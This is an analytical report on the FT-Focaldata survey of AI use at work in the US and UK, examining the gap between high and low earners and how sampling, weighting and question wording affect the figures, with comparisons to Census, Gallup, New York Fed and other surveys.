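# The FT-Focaldata survey on pay and AI use at work

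## What did the FT survey find?

The FT-Focaldata tracker is a repeated survey of how workers in the United States and the United Kingdom use artificial intelligence (AI) at work. Its first results came out on 23 April 2026. In *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens*, Financial Times journalists Madhumita Murgia and John Burn-Murdoch reported that more than 60 per cent of the best-paid workers use AI daily, compared with 16 per cent of lower earners. They saw this gap as a warning that earnings could become more unequal if AI makes people more productive and mostly the well-paid use it.

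The FT produces the tracker with Focaldata, a research company, which published a white paper on the same day. About 4,000 workers took the survey in late February and early March 2026, somewhat more of them in the UK than in the US. Focaldata (2026) planned to repeat it every month, covering the tools people use, the productivity gains they perceive, the barriers they face and the effects on the labour market. No results from a later wave had been found by early December 2026, so the published figures come from a single wave nine months earlier.

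Some of the results appeared only in The AI Shift, a newsletter that Burn-Murdoch writes with Sarah O'Connor, the paper's employment columnist. According to InPublishing's *FT launches new weekly newsletter*, the FT started the weekly newsletter to examine how AI is changing work. The 23 April issue, *Will AI widen inequality between workers?*, covers training, job expectations and the contrast between coders and writers.

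### What workers use AI for

The AI tools in question are mostly generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. A worker types a question into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and a model trained on a very large body of text composes a reply. Writing and coding assistants suggest the next sentence or lines of code inside a word processor or a programmer's editor. Agents work towards a goal through a series of steps with little supervision, for example finding the relevant files, changing them and testing the result. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

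According to Focaldata, people at work use AI most often for tasks such as research and editing. These are core activities in consultancy, finance and law, so the white paper places this wave of automation in offices, whereas earlier waves changed factories and warehouses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked US workers about ten work tasks in an August 2026 survey, *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, and found some AI use in every one. Among workers who do each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25 per cent for maintaining records to 57 per cent for designing systems and software.

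AI usually does part of a task and the worker does the rest. Epoch AI found that workers reported saving time on 37 per cent of tasks when AI did only part of the work, and on 53 per cent when it did most or all of it. They used 66 per cent of the outputs unchanged or with minor edits. A fifth of respondents said AI now handles at least one task they would once have passed to a colleague or contractor. British workers give AI an even smaller role. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, from March 2026, only 6 per cent said they use AI for "most" or "all" of their work.

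Light editing is risky because generative AI can produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. O'Connor noted in the Financial Times that, in the week the tracker came out, the elite law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a US bankruptcy court that one of its major filings contained several. The tracker measures only use, so heavy use by well-paid people doesn't show that they use AI well.

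### How many use it, and how often

The main results of the first wave, from the white paper and the two FT articles, are these:

- 65 per cent of workers have used AI at least once in their job.
- Fewer than one in five use it daily.
- About half use it less than once a month or never.
- On any given workday, about a quarter of UK workers and almost a third of US workers use AI tools.
- More than 60 per cent of the best-paid use AI daily, against 16 per cent of lower earners.
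- Use differs mainly between occupations. Junior and senior lawyers, for instance, use AI at similar rates.
- Men use AI more than women do, in sectors as different as technology, education and retail.
- The heaviest users are in their thirties and have long tenure, that is, many years with the same employer.
- 14 per cent have had formal AI training from their employer, and a further 21 per cent have had informal guidance.
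- Corporate training is the strongest single driver of AI use at work.

According to the first three figures, about 35 per cent of the workforce have never used AI for their job, and roughly 15 per cent have tried it but use it less than once a month. Somewhat more than 30 per cent use it at least monthly but not every day, and the rest use it daily. Because daily users are such a minority, the best-paid group in the headline can only be a small share of the workforce.

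The workday figures are higher than the daily ones because they include people who use AI on some workdays but not all. Someone who opens a chatbot every Monday and Thursday is not a daily user, but counts as a user on two workdays out of five. Both measures are legitimate, but comparing one with the other can suggest growth, or a national difference, that comes only from the different questions.

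Other data also show that many workers use AI but few use it daily. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports a Gallup survey of 23,068 US employees in August 2025. Forty-five per cent used AI at work at least a few times a year, 23 per cent at least a few times a week and only 10 per cent daily, up from 8 per cent a quarter earlier. Use was already rising before the tracker began, which is a reason to treat the tracker's levels as minimum estimates for late 2026.

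Focaldata calls the AI revolution "still very much in its infancy" and warns of a two-tier economy, in which some sectors and roles make large productivity gains while others continue to grow slowly. It sees early evidence of this in the higher use of AI among senior and better-paid staff. This shows that use is unequal, but not that productivity has become more unequal as a result. O'Connor cautions that workers' own reports of their gains are a weak guide to whether it has.

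The age result surprised the experts the FT consulted, since one might expect the youngest workers to be the keenest on AI. The economics blog Marginal Revolution also highlighted this finding when it linked to the story in *Which workers are using AI the most and best?* (2026). One possible explanation is that AI is more useful to people who already know their job well and can tell a good answer from a bad one.

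O'Connor was struck more by the training figures, which show that roughly two-thirds of workers have had neither training nor guidance. This is more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, and training is not especially expensive to provide. AI has little relevance to some of those workers' jobs. For the rest, she suggests in the Financial Times that many companies may still be working out whether and how to use it. The British data are consistent with this: only 25 per cent of those who use AI at work told YouGov that their organisation directly required it. Most of the spread has therefore come from workers who took up the tools without being told to. This also complicates the claim that training is the strongest driver of AI use, because a firm whose staff already use AI has more reason to train them.

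### What workers and managers expect

In the tracker, workers also predicted how AI will affect jobs in their own industry and in the whole economy over the next five to ten years. Managers predicted how it will affect their own staff numbers over the next year.

| Who answered, and about what | Expect fewer jobs (%) | Expect more jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, own industry | 38 | 17 |
| Workers, whole economy | 51 | 18 |
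| UK managers, own staff | 25 | 16 |
| US managers, own staff | 22 | 28 |

Workers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on the whole economy than on their own industry. The share of optimists was about the same in both cases, at 17 and 18 per cent. The most common answer for their own industry was that AI would not make much difference, but many of the people who gave that answer expected losses across the whole economy.

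O'Connor's explanation in the Financial Times is that people know the awkward details of their own jobs and can see how hard those jobs would be to automate completely, while other people's jobs look simpler. She knows no lawyers who think software could entirely replace lawyers, but plenty of non-lawyers who expect it to. She concludes that people's forecasts for their own industries are probably more useful than their forecasts for others.

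The pattern is well supported. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a US poll from a year earlier, found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the following spring, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic. When YouGov asked respondents how much of their current job AI could do, 10 per cent said "most" and 1 per cent said all of it.

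It is harder to say whether the insiders are right. The economy is the sum of its industries, so the two sets of answers are consistent only if heavy losses occur in a few industries where workers expect them, and workers elsewhere are right to expect little change. Otherwise one set is mistaken. O'Connor's argument favours the insiders, but people who know a job well may not know what AI will be able to do in ten years, and few can judge impartially whether their own trade has a future.

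Managers were asked about a much shorter period. In the UK, more of them expect AI to reduce their staff than to increase it, while in the US more expect an increase. The shares expecting cuts are close, at 25 per cent in the UK and 22 per cent in the US, so most of the difference comes from the larger share of US managers who expect to add people. Focaldata reports that the countries' different mix of industries does not fully explain this, and offers no other cause.

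These percentages count managers, not the number of jobs each has in mind. A manager who expects to lose one post out of fifty counts the same as one who expects to lose half the team. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for amounts. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment at theirs by 0.5 per cent. Both numbers are small, and nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. The employees' answer also extends O'Connor's pattern to people's own employers. People are most pessimistic about the economy, less so about their industry, and mildly hopeful about their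 own employer. The surveys cover different countries and time spans, so this comparison is loose.

Focaldata singles out junior roles in consultancy, finance and law, finding evidence that they "may be at acute risk from automation". The worry is reasonable because the tasks for which workers use AI most are common at firms in these fields. But workers would also use AI for these tasks if it were helping them do more, and the white paper leaves open whether AI will mostly assist workers or replace them.

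### Coders and writers

Views of AI vary between professions as much as use does. Workers who write code for their jobs, mainly developers and analysts, report some of the most positive views of AI in the workplace. Professional writers, among whom the FT counts copywriters, content creators, translators and editors, are more negative than any other professional group. They are also more negative than blue-collar workers and people who do not use AI at all.

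Both groups produce kinds of text that AI tools are good at generating, so the contrast needs explaining. Burn-Murdoch suggests in the Financial Times that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that the effect of AI depends on which of them it automates. For developers and analysts, typing out code has usually been the laborious step between having an idea and seeing it work, so automating it leaves more time for ideas. For writers, the writing is the product, the part they take pride in, and where much of their thinking happens, so little of the job remains if AI does it.

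He suggests this tentatively, because the survey did not test it, though it matches anecdotes he had heard. At least two other things could also explain the answers. Coders may have better tools. O'Connor is fairly confident that AI agents have raised the output of senior developers, but sees no solid evidence yet for other kinds of work. Writers may also fear for their income, regardless of how they feel about the craft.

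Translators belong to the unhappy group, and AI reached their work early. O'Connor returned to them in *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a later issue of the Financial Times newsletter. She reports that they are faring badly because a specialist job has become fragmented and routine, which may not be the problem an outsider would expect. The work continues with less of what made it worth doing, which is close to what Burn-Murdoch's account predicts.

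## Who counts as a high earner, and how firm are the figures?

Focaldata surveyed 2,365 workers in the UK between 26 February and 2 March 2026 and 1,754 in the US between 6 and 9 March, according to the poll details in the Financial Times. The combined sample of 4,119 is large enough to describe workers as a whole, but the headline compares two pay groups, and the better-paid one may contain only a few hundred people. Neither the FT nor Focaldata's introduction to the white paper states the salary at which a worker joins the "best-paid" or gives the wording of the question about how often people use AI. How far to trust the 60 and 16 per cent figures depends on how Focaldata built the sample and on what the other published figures imply about the size of the two groups.

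### Weighting

No survey sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters correct the mix by counting some respondents more heavily than others. If graduates make up 50 per cent of a sample but 40 per cent of the population, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2. For the tracker, Focaldata weighted each country's sample by age, gender, region, education, ethnicity, political interest and past vote.

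This is a typical list for a political poll. YouGov's UK list is almost the same, according to a description of its methods on the website of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. YouGov takes its targets from the census, official population estimates, election results and large random surveys such as the Labour Force Survey. It also weights by social class, which British pollsters work out from occupation. The tracker's list includes neither occupation nor pay, although the headline is about pay and the FT found that AI use differs mainly between occupations.

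Weighting by education corrects some of this, because graduates earn more on average and more often work at a desk. But it won't correct a sample with too many management consultants and too few primary-school teachers, because both are graduates.

If the sample contains too many high earners, the overall figures will be less accurate than those for each pay group. For example, if high earners were 9 per cent of the workforce but 15 per cent of the sample, and 60 per cent of them and 16 per cent of everyone else used AI daily, the survey would put daily use at almost 23 per cent of workers when the true figure was 20 per cent. The rate for each pay group would still be right.

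Those rates will be inaccurate if the sample has the wrong mix of jobs within a pay group, which could easily happen among lower earners. As an invented example, suppose desk workers made up 60 per cent of lower earners in the sample but 45 per cent in reality, and that 24 per cent of desk workers and 4 per cent of the others used AI daily. The survey would then report that 16 per cent of lower earners used AI daily, when the true share was 13 per cent. Errors of a few percentage points are quite possible.

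### Recruitment from online panels

The FT's poll details do not cover how respondents were recruited, but Focaldata has described its usual method. In a set of tables from January 2022, Focaldata said that it surveys people online, draws them from a global network of panels, and uses machine learning to screen out those who answer inconsistently or inattentively. According to its *Data collection* page, the network has more than 4,600 panels with over 100 million members, and software picks the respondents for each survey. Other companies own the panels and pay members to take part.

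People volunteer for opt-in panels like these, which find members through sources such as airline loyalty lists, professional associations and online advertisements. Gallup points out that because opt-in panels do not recruit at random, nobody knows how likely any given person was to be in the sample. *Who are the online panelists*, an article on survey methods, adds that recruiting partly online favours people with digital skills. People who fill in online surveys for money are probably readier than most to try a chatbot, so the tracker is likely to overstate AI use.

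An online panel may not overstate AI use equally in both pay groups. Nearly all well-paid office workers are comfortable online, whether or not they belong to a panel. A cleaner or warehouse worker who joins one may differ much more from colleagues who never would. If so, the 16 per cent figure for lower earners is more inflated than the 60 per cent for high earners, and the true gap is wider than the published one.

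Dishonest respondents could have the opposite effect. Focaldata's *A Guide to Data Quality for Online Panel Research in 2022* estimated that about 5 per cent of the people who enter a typical survey are fraudulent and another 15 per cent are disengaged. In surveys of 20 minutes or more, over 40 per cent of respondents were of poor quality. Focaldata removes 35 per cent of respondents on average, against an industry norm that it puts at 10 per cent. In a later article, Focaldata reported that more than 12,000 people entered three recent studies and only 40 per cent remained in the final data, after panel checks, drop-outs and its own filters. It also warned that AI-powered bots can now pass older quality checks.

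A few people giving false answers would have little effect on the full sample of 4,119 but could distort the results for a small top group. If one respondent in a hundred, about 41 people, falsely claimed both a high salary and daily AI use, then in a top group of 370 with a reported daily-use rate of 60 per cent, the rate among genuine members would be 55 per cent. Respondents who clicked at random would instead make the gap between the two pay groups look smaller than it is.

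According to the 2022 guide, filtering out disengaged respondents can itself bias a sample, because they tend to be busy, young and on their phones. Weighting by age restores the share of young people, but those who remain may be less busy than those who were removed. This is a reason for some caution about the finding that workers in their thirties use AI more than the youngest workers.

### How large is the top group?

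The FT compares the best-paid with "the lower earners", but Shadow AI Watch, a website about unapproved AI use in companies, gave 16 per cent as the rate among the "lowest earners". That suggests people at the bottom of the pay scale, whereas the FT's lower earners may be everyone outside the top group, including many people on good salaries. The site also wrote that the gap holds across seniority levels, although the FT had reported that junior and senior members of the same profession use AI at similar rates.

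Focaldata says in *Polling & MRP* that it is a member of the British Polling Council and will publish full tables and methodology for every public poll, so the pay thresholds should be on record. If the actual pay bands are available, they are preferable to the estimates that follow.

Even without the bands, the published percentages limit how large the top group can be. Let *h* be the share of workers who are high earners and *t* the share of all workers who use AI daily. If 60 per cent of high earners and 16 per cent of everyone else do so, then

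*t* = 0.60*h* + 0.16(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = (*t* − 0.16) / 0.44.

Fewer than one in five workers use AI daily, so *t* is at most 0.20. High earners are then at most 0.04 / 0.44, or about 9 per cent, of workers. At that limit, there would be about 370 of them among the respondents in the two countries together. Although high earners are much more likely to use AI daily, they would make up only about 27 per cent of daily users, because other workers would outnumber them ten to one.

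The calculation assumes that the two groups between them include everyone, that all three percentages come from the same question, and that the FT and Focaldata combined the two countries in the same way. Small departures from this do not change the picture much:

- If the 16 per cent is a rounded 15.5, the limit rises to 10 per cent.
- If "more than 60 per cent" means 65, it falls to 8.
- If a third of workers sit in a middle pay group and 20 per cent of them use AI daily, it falls to 6.
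- If a tenth of respondents declined to give their pay, and only 10 per cent of those use AI daily, it rises to between 10 and 11.

### Daily use or use on a given workday?

If the top group is 9 per cent of workers, AI use would have to drop from 60 to 16 per cent at a single salary threshold. That would be odd, because people just below a threshold usually do much the same work as people just above it. A gradual decline is more likely. For example, if AI use were 60 per cent in the best-paid tenth of workers, 30 per cent in the next four tenths and 16 per cent in the bottom half, the total would be 26 per cent, well above Focaldata's figure for daily use.

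But 26 per cent is close to the share of workers who use AI on a given workday. The Financial Times puts that share at about a quarter in the UK and almost a third in the US, which average about 28 per cent when weighted by number of respondents.

Occasional users can easily account for the gap between this and the daily figure. If 18 per cent of workers use AI every day and another 20 per cent use it on half their working days, then 28 per cent use it on an average day, with 10 of those points coming from the second group. The rest of the first wave is consistent with this, since the 32 per cent or so who use AI at least monthly but not every day would need to average about one and a half days a week to supply those 10 points.

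The headline may therefore describe use on a given workday, which a journalist could easily shorten to "daily". In that case *t* is 0.28 and *h* is 0.12 / 0.44, so the "best-paid" would be about 27 per cent of workers and 58 per cent of the people using AI on an average day.

Other surveys also support this view. If the two pay groups include everyone and the headline does mean daily use, at least 16 per cent of all workers must use AI daily, because neither group is below that. Yet YouGov's figures imply about 11 per cent of British workers, and Shadow AI Watch cites a Gallup survey from February 2026 that found 13 per cent in the US. Gallup's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was still only 15 per cent, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Under the daily reading, the tracker's lower earners would be more likely to use AI daily than the average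 worker in any of these three surveys. An online sample that overstates AI use could produce the same result, so the comparison is not decisive.

Surveys also tend to use broad pay bands. Epoch AI, for example, compared users of AI services by household income with a top bracket of $100,000 or more, which includes a large share of American households. A top band that broad would be far more consistent with the 27 per cent figure than with the 9 per cent one.

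The wording, however, supports the daily-use reading. The FT wrote "daily", and Focaldata's introduction places daily use in "a narrow band of demographics", which fits a small top group. On balance, the numbers make the workday reading somewhat more likely, but only the full tables can show which reading is right.

### Margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. For a share *p* among *n* people, 95 per cent of random samples give a result within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the true share. This is 5 percentage points for a share of 60 per cent among 370 people, and just over 1 point for a share of 16 per cent among the other 3,750.

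The table applies the same formulas to several possible totals, always assuming rates of 60 per cent for high earners and 16 per cent for everyone else.

| Measure and overall share of workers | High earners as share of workers (%) | High earners in sample | Margin of error on the 60 per cent (points) | High earners as share of AI users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use, 18% | 5 | 190 | 7 | 15 |
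| Daily use, 20% | 9 | 370 | 5 | 27 |
| Given workday, UK only, 25% | 20 | 480 | 4 | 49 |
| Given workday, both countries, 28% | 27 | 1,120 | 3 | 58 |
| Given workday, US only, 32% | 36 | 640 | 4 | 68 |

These margins are too small because the formula assumes random selection, which opt-in panels do not use, and ignores weighting. When some people count for more than others, the sample is in effect smaller than its headcount. The usual correction, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, calculates this effective size by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. If half of the 370 high earners had a weight of 0.5 and half a weight of 1.5, they would be equivalent to about 300 equally weighted people, and the margin would grow from 5 points to between 5 and 6. Epoch AI makes this correction in its analysis of who gets AI tools from an employer. The FT's poll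 details don't include margins of error.

Sampling error of this size can't explain a gap of 44 points, but it does limit comparisons between countries and over time. A top group of 370 people would include roughly 210 in the UK and 160 in the US, with margins of about 7 and 8 points before weighting, so the tracker could not reliably show which country's high earners use AI more. If the next wave had a top group of the same size, its rate would have to change by about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance.

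### What respondents mean by "daily"

All these figures are self-reported, and people may interpret "daily" differently. Someone who works three days a week and uses AI on each of them might answer "daily" or "a few times a week". Part-time work is more common among lower earners, especially if the FT sorted people by annual pay, so this could lower their reported rate of daily use even if they use AI on the same share of their working days as high earners. People may also disagree about whether AI includes the summary at the top of a search page and suggested email replies, or only chatbots.

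Some respondents may also misreport their AI use deliberately. A manager may overstate it to seem up to date, while a clerk whose employer bans chatbots may hide it. Both would widen the reported gap. People have less reason to do this on an anonymous online form than in an interview, but some may still do it.

People can answer more accurately when asked about a fixed, recent period. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked about the previous week. Among those who used AI at work, 26 per cent of people aged 18 to 49 and 20 per cent of older people said they used it daily. The tracker's published figures imply that up to 31 per cent of people who have ever used AI in their job use it daily. This is only a rough check because the two surveys define users differently, but it gives no sign that the tracker's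 daily figure is greatly inflated.

### How far could the gap shrink?

Suppose every likely error exaggerated the gap at once. Allowing for false respondents might lower the high earners' rate from 60 to 55 per cent, and allowing for an unlucky sample could take off another 6 points, leaving 49. The FT may also have used similar salary thresholds in both countries. Because American pay is higher, Americans would then be over-represented in the top group, and they would raise its rate because more of them use AI on a given workday. The two countries differ by only about 7 points, so subtracting the full difference would still leave 42 per cent. If part-time workers' answers hid some regular use, the lower earners' true rate might be 20 per cent instead of 16, which would leave a gap of 22 points.

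The gap would then be 22 points, half the published one, and high earners would still be twice as likely to use AI. These errors are unlikely to all occur together and in the same direction. If the online panel mainly overstates use among lower earners, and their true rate is 13 per cent, high earners are more than four and a half times as likely to use it. The first wave is therefore good evidence that well-paid workers in the US and UK are at least twice as likely as other workers to use AI at work, and probably three or four times as likely. It does not establish whether most AI users are well paid, because the well-paid share ranges from 27 to 58 per cent depending on which measure the headline used.

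## Do other surveys find the same gap?

Surveys of American workers also find that better-paid people use AI more, but the size of the gap varies. The FT's figures of 60 and 16 per cent give a ratio of almost four to one, while the other surveys' ratios between the top and bottom groups range from 1.6 to just over 4. None of the other surveys compares daily use between pay groups as the FT did, so much of the variation comes from differences in definitions.

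The closest equivalent is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's consumer survey, which added questions on AI in November 2025. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), 66.3 per cent of workers earning over $200,000 had used AI in their job in the previous twelve months, against 15.9 per cent of those earning under $50,000.

The largest of the other surveys is a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults, including 20,275 workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI and Time at Work* to find out who saves time with AI. In *AI at Work* (2026), the progressive economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative presents a poll that the research company Ipsos carried out for it. The oldest figures are from June 2025. The Census Bureau published them in *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*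 (2026), and USAFacts breaks them down by household income in *How many Americans are using AI*.

| Source | Who answered, and when | What counts as use | Top and bottom groups | Top (%) | Bottom (%) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Focaldata tracker | 4,119 US and UK workers, Feb–Mar 2026 | Daily use for work | Pay: "best-paid" and lower earners | 60+ | 16 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
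| Liberty Street Economics | Employed US adults, Nov 2025 | Any use in the job in 12 months | Pay: over $200,000 and under $50,000 | 66 | 16 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| Lazer and colleagues | 20,275 US workers, Jun–Aug 2026 | Monthly use that saves at least an hour a week | Household income: $100,000 or more and under $50,000 | 54 | 19 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| USAFacts, from Census data | 7,485 US adults, Jun 2025 | Any use by anyone in the household in 2 months | Household income: $150,000 or more and under $25,000 | 77 | 40 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
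| Groundwork Collaborative | 1,309 employed US adults, Jun 2026 | Any use at work | College graduates, and non-graduates earning under $50,000 | 80 | 50 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The odds of using AI are the number of users divided by the number of non-users. A rate of 60 per cent gives odds of 60/40, or 1.5, and a rate of 16 per cent gives 16/84, or 0.19. Dividing 1.5 by 0.19 gives the FT's odds ratio of 7.9. The Census and Northeastern surveys have different simple ratios, 1.9 and 2.8, but almost the same odds ratio. This suggests that they differ mainly in how strictly they define use.

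### Why the gap is wider for daily use

The ratio between two groups' rates of AI use shrinks as use becomes more common, because neither rate can exceed 100 per cent. If half of lower earners have tried AI, high earners can be at most twice as likely to have done so.

Suppose that AI's usefulness to workers follows a bell curve in each pay group, with the high earners' curve shifted upwards. Workers try AI if its usefulness passes a low threshold, and use it daily if it passes a high one. For 60 per cent of high earners and 16 per cent of lower earners to pass the high threshold, the two curves must be 1.25 standard deviations apart. At a threshold low enough for half of lower earners to pass, about 89 per cent of high earners pass too, and the ratio between the two groups' shares falls from 3.75 to 1.8. The odds ratio stays at about eight, and the gap narrows only from 44 to 39 percentage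 points.

The same workforce can therefore have a ratio of nearly four for daily use and less than two for any use. Groundwork's figures of 80 and 50 per cent are fairly close to what this simple model predicts, although its top group is graduates rather than high earners.

The U.S. Census Bureau's March 2026 survey, which gives results by education, provides direct evidence of the same effect. Of the workers who had ever used AI in their job, 75 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree had used it in the previous week, compared with 59 per cent of those with a high school diploma or less. The ratio between the two groups is therefore about 1.27 times as large for use in the previous week as for ever having used AI.

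One result seems to point the other way, but it measures the variety of uses rather than their frequency. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) analysed the individual responses to the June 2025 Census survey. It found that, among households that used AI, income made little difference to how many of seven purposes people used it for. Only households above $150,000 stood out clearly, with about 15 per cent more purposes than the poorest. On this measure, a programmer who uses AI all day for work projects has one purpose, fewer than someone who has used it only twice, once for a recipe and once for help with a birthday poem.

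### How household income blurs the picture

Household income includes the pay of everyone in the home, so a part-time shop assistant married to a surgeon is a lower earner in a survey of individual pay but in the top group in a survey of household income. Lazer and colleagues' top group is also broad. It starts at $100,000, and Epoch AI calculates that half of US adults live in households with at least that income.

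Grouping workers by household income instead of their own pay can make the gap look much smaller. Suppose 20 per cent of workers are high earners, and that 60 per cent of them use AI daily, compared with 16 per cent of everyone else. Suppose also that half of all workers live in better-off households, and that this half includes nine-tenths of the high earners. High earners are then 36 per cent of workers in the better-off half and 4 per cent in the other half, so daily use is 32 per cent in the better-off half and 18 per cent in the other. The ratio is 1.8 by household income, compared with 3.75 by own pay. Comparing the better-off half with just the poorest households would raise the ratio only slightly, because at least 16 per cent of workers in any group would still use AI daily.

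The Census figures have another problem that works in the opposite direction. The Atlanta Regional Commission's *Inside Atlanta's AI Habits* reproduces the question, which asked whether "you or anyone in your household" had used an AI tool in the last two months. A retired couple would count as users if a grandson living with them used a chatbot for homework. The definition of AI was also broad, and its examples included virtual assistants and online translation.

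Some of the Census gap must come from household size. Larger households are more likely to contain at least one AI user, and high-income households tend to be larger because they often have two earners. If every person had a 40 per cent chance of using AI, independently of the others, 40 per cent of people living alone would report use in their household, compared with 64 per cent of two-person homes and 78 per cent of three-person homes. The lowest and highest of these figures are almost exactly the Census rates for the poorest and richest groups, even though income has no effect on AI use in this example. The example exaggerates the effect of household size, because couples and families often share habits and most rich households are not three times the size of poor ones.

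These figures often appear beside the FT's because both came out on 23 April 2026. Bailey (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute think tank in *Who Benefits From AI?*, treats the two as similar findings. Bailey gives the Census rates as 77 per cent for households earning at least $150,000 and 42 per cent for those under $25,000. USAFacts has 76.7 and 40.2 per cent, and Ford and Ford's calculations from the individual responses give 76.3 and 39.2. A rate of about 40 per cent for the poorest group is therefore better supported than 42, although the richest group's rate is 1.8 to 2 times as high in all three versions. More important, the Census Bureau collected the answers eight months before the FT's fieldwork and describes its survey as an experimental product.

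The Census data are more useful for the shape of the gap than for its size. In Ford and Ford's seven income bands, from lowest to highest, the share of households using AI was 39, 43, 45, 57, 59, 66 and 76 per cent. The share rises at every step, most sharply at $50,000 rather than at the top. This makes it less likely that the FT's headline reflects a sharp divide between a small elite and everyone else.

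### Who saves the time

Lazer and colleagues measured the benefits of AI as well as its use. In their survey, 45 per cent of workers used AI for work at least once a month, and 33 per cent used it that often and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9 per cent of workers who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the hours saved.

A few people reporting very large savings is almost enough on its own to produce such concentration. If the 9 per cent saved ten hours a week each on average, that would be 90 hours for every 100 workers. The other 24 per cent who saved time would account for the other 90 hours, or less than four hours each. That is still a lot for a tool that many of them first tried within the last three years, so others can gain even when half of the hours go to one worker in eleven.

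The time savings also rise with income. Of workers in households with incomes of at least $100,000, 54 per cent saved an hour or more a week, compared with 19 per cent of those in households under $50,000. Most of this difference comes from how many workers use AI, as the figures by education show. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74 per cent used AI monthly and 59 per cent saved time, so about 80 per cent of users saved time. Among high school graduates, 30 per cent used AI monthly and 20 per cent saved time, or about 67 per cent of users. The more educated group was 2.5 times as likely to use AI, but its users were only 1.2 times as likely to save time.

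When Lazer and colleagues valued each saved hour according to household income, the top 10 per cent of workers accounted for 68 per cent of the total value. This figure deserves less weight than the count of hours, because multiplying by income makes any distribution more unequal. Using household income also means that an hour saved by a shop worker married to a surgeon would count at the surgeon's rate. The hours are also guesses, since few people know how long a task would have taken them without AI.

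Gallup's October 2026 job quality study, run with the non-profits Jobs for the Future and the Families & Workers Fund, found a similar pattern using a broader measure than pay. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees who use AI say they work faster and more creatively, but that they are also more likely to hold good jobs already. According to *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* (Peck, 2026), only about four in ten workers say they have a decent job. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) puts weekly AI use in the study at 28 per cent of employees. A job can be good without being especially well paid, so the study supports the direction of the FT's finding but has little bearing on its size.

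Workers' expectations of AI also differ by pay. In the Groundwork poll, four in ten workers earning more than $100,000 thought AI would help with their work and improve their job. Among those earning under $50,000, more than one in five thought it would make their job harder or less fulfilling, and 10 per cent thought it would replace them altogether, twice the share among high earners. Some lower-paid workers who avoid AI may have considered it and decided that it has little to offer them.

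### Where the tracker is out of line

In the tracker, 65 per cent of workers have used AI in their job at least once. The figure is somewhat lower in most recent US surveys. The U.S. Census Bureau found 55 per cent in March 2026, counting anyone who had used AI for at least one of eleven work tasks. Lazer and colleagues' figures also add up to 55 per cent if workers who had tried AI only once or twice are included. The closest match is Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), with 63 per cent, but more than a third of those users said they used AI "rarely".

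The tracker's figure for daily use, just under 20 per cent, is somewhat higher than those in two other surveys. The Ipsos poll three months later found 17 per cent, and Gallup's February survey found 13 per cent. Gallup's survey had 23,717 respondents, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

Its use of an online panel could explain this. Ipsos invites people at randomly chosen addresses to join its panel and gives them a tablet and an internet connection if they have none. The Northeastern sample consists of online volunteers, as Focaldata's samples usually do. In June, 39 per cent of Ipsos's respondents used AI at work at least a few times a month. In the Northeastern survey, which began five days after the Ipsos poll ended, 45 per cent used it at least once a month. Northeastern's slightly lower threshold accounts for part of the difference, but the direction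 of the difference is also consistent with volunteers being keener on AI than other people.

The surveys conflict much more sharply over lower earners. The New York Fed found that 16 per cent of workers earning under $50,000 had used AI *at all* in a year, and four months later the FT reported that 16 per cent of lower earners used it *every day*. Some of the difference could arise because the FT's group may include many people who earn more than $50,000, and because AI use was growing. But daily users are at most 31 per cent of the people in the tracker who have ever used AI at work. Applying that share to the New York Fed's figure would give a daily rate of about 5 per cent for workers earning under $50,000.

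The New York Fed found lower rates of AI use than the FT, but its data imply a wider gap. By the bell-curve reasoning above, rates of 66 and 16 per cent for any use put the two groups 1.4 standard deviations apart. If the threshold were high enough that only 5 per cent of the lower group met it, about 41 per cent of the top group would, a ratio of eight to one. The gap is wider partly because people earning over $200,000 are likely to be a more select group than the FT's best-paid.

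Groundwork's poll points the other way. Half of its low-paid workers without a degree used AI at least rarely, three times the New York Fed's rate for workers earning under $50,000. Seven months of growth can hardly explain all of that difference, and the wording probably matters more. Ipsos asked about "artificial intelligence (AI) tools or applications" and offered "rarely" as an answer, which encourages people to count an occasional experiment or an AI feature inside another program. The New York Fed asked about generative AI tools. Lower-paid workers who use AI mostly use it lightly, so their measured rate depends heavily on whether a question captures light use. High earners who use it all the time will say yes to almost any wording, so the surveys differ on the size of the gap largely because they differ on how many low-paid workers use AI.

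### British evidence

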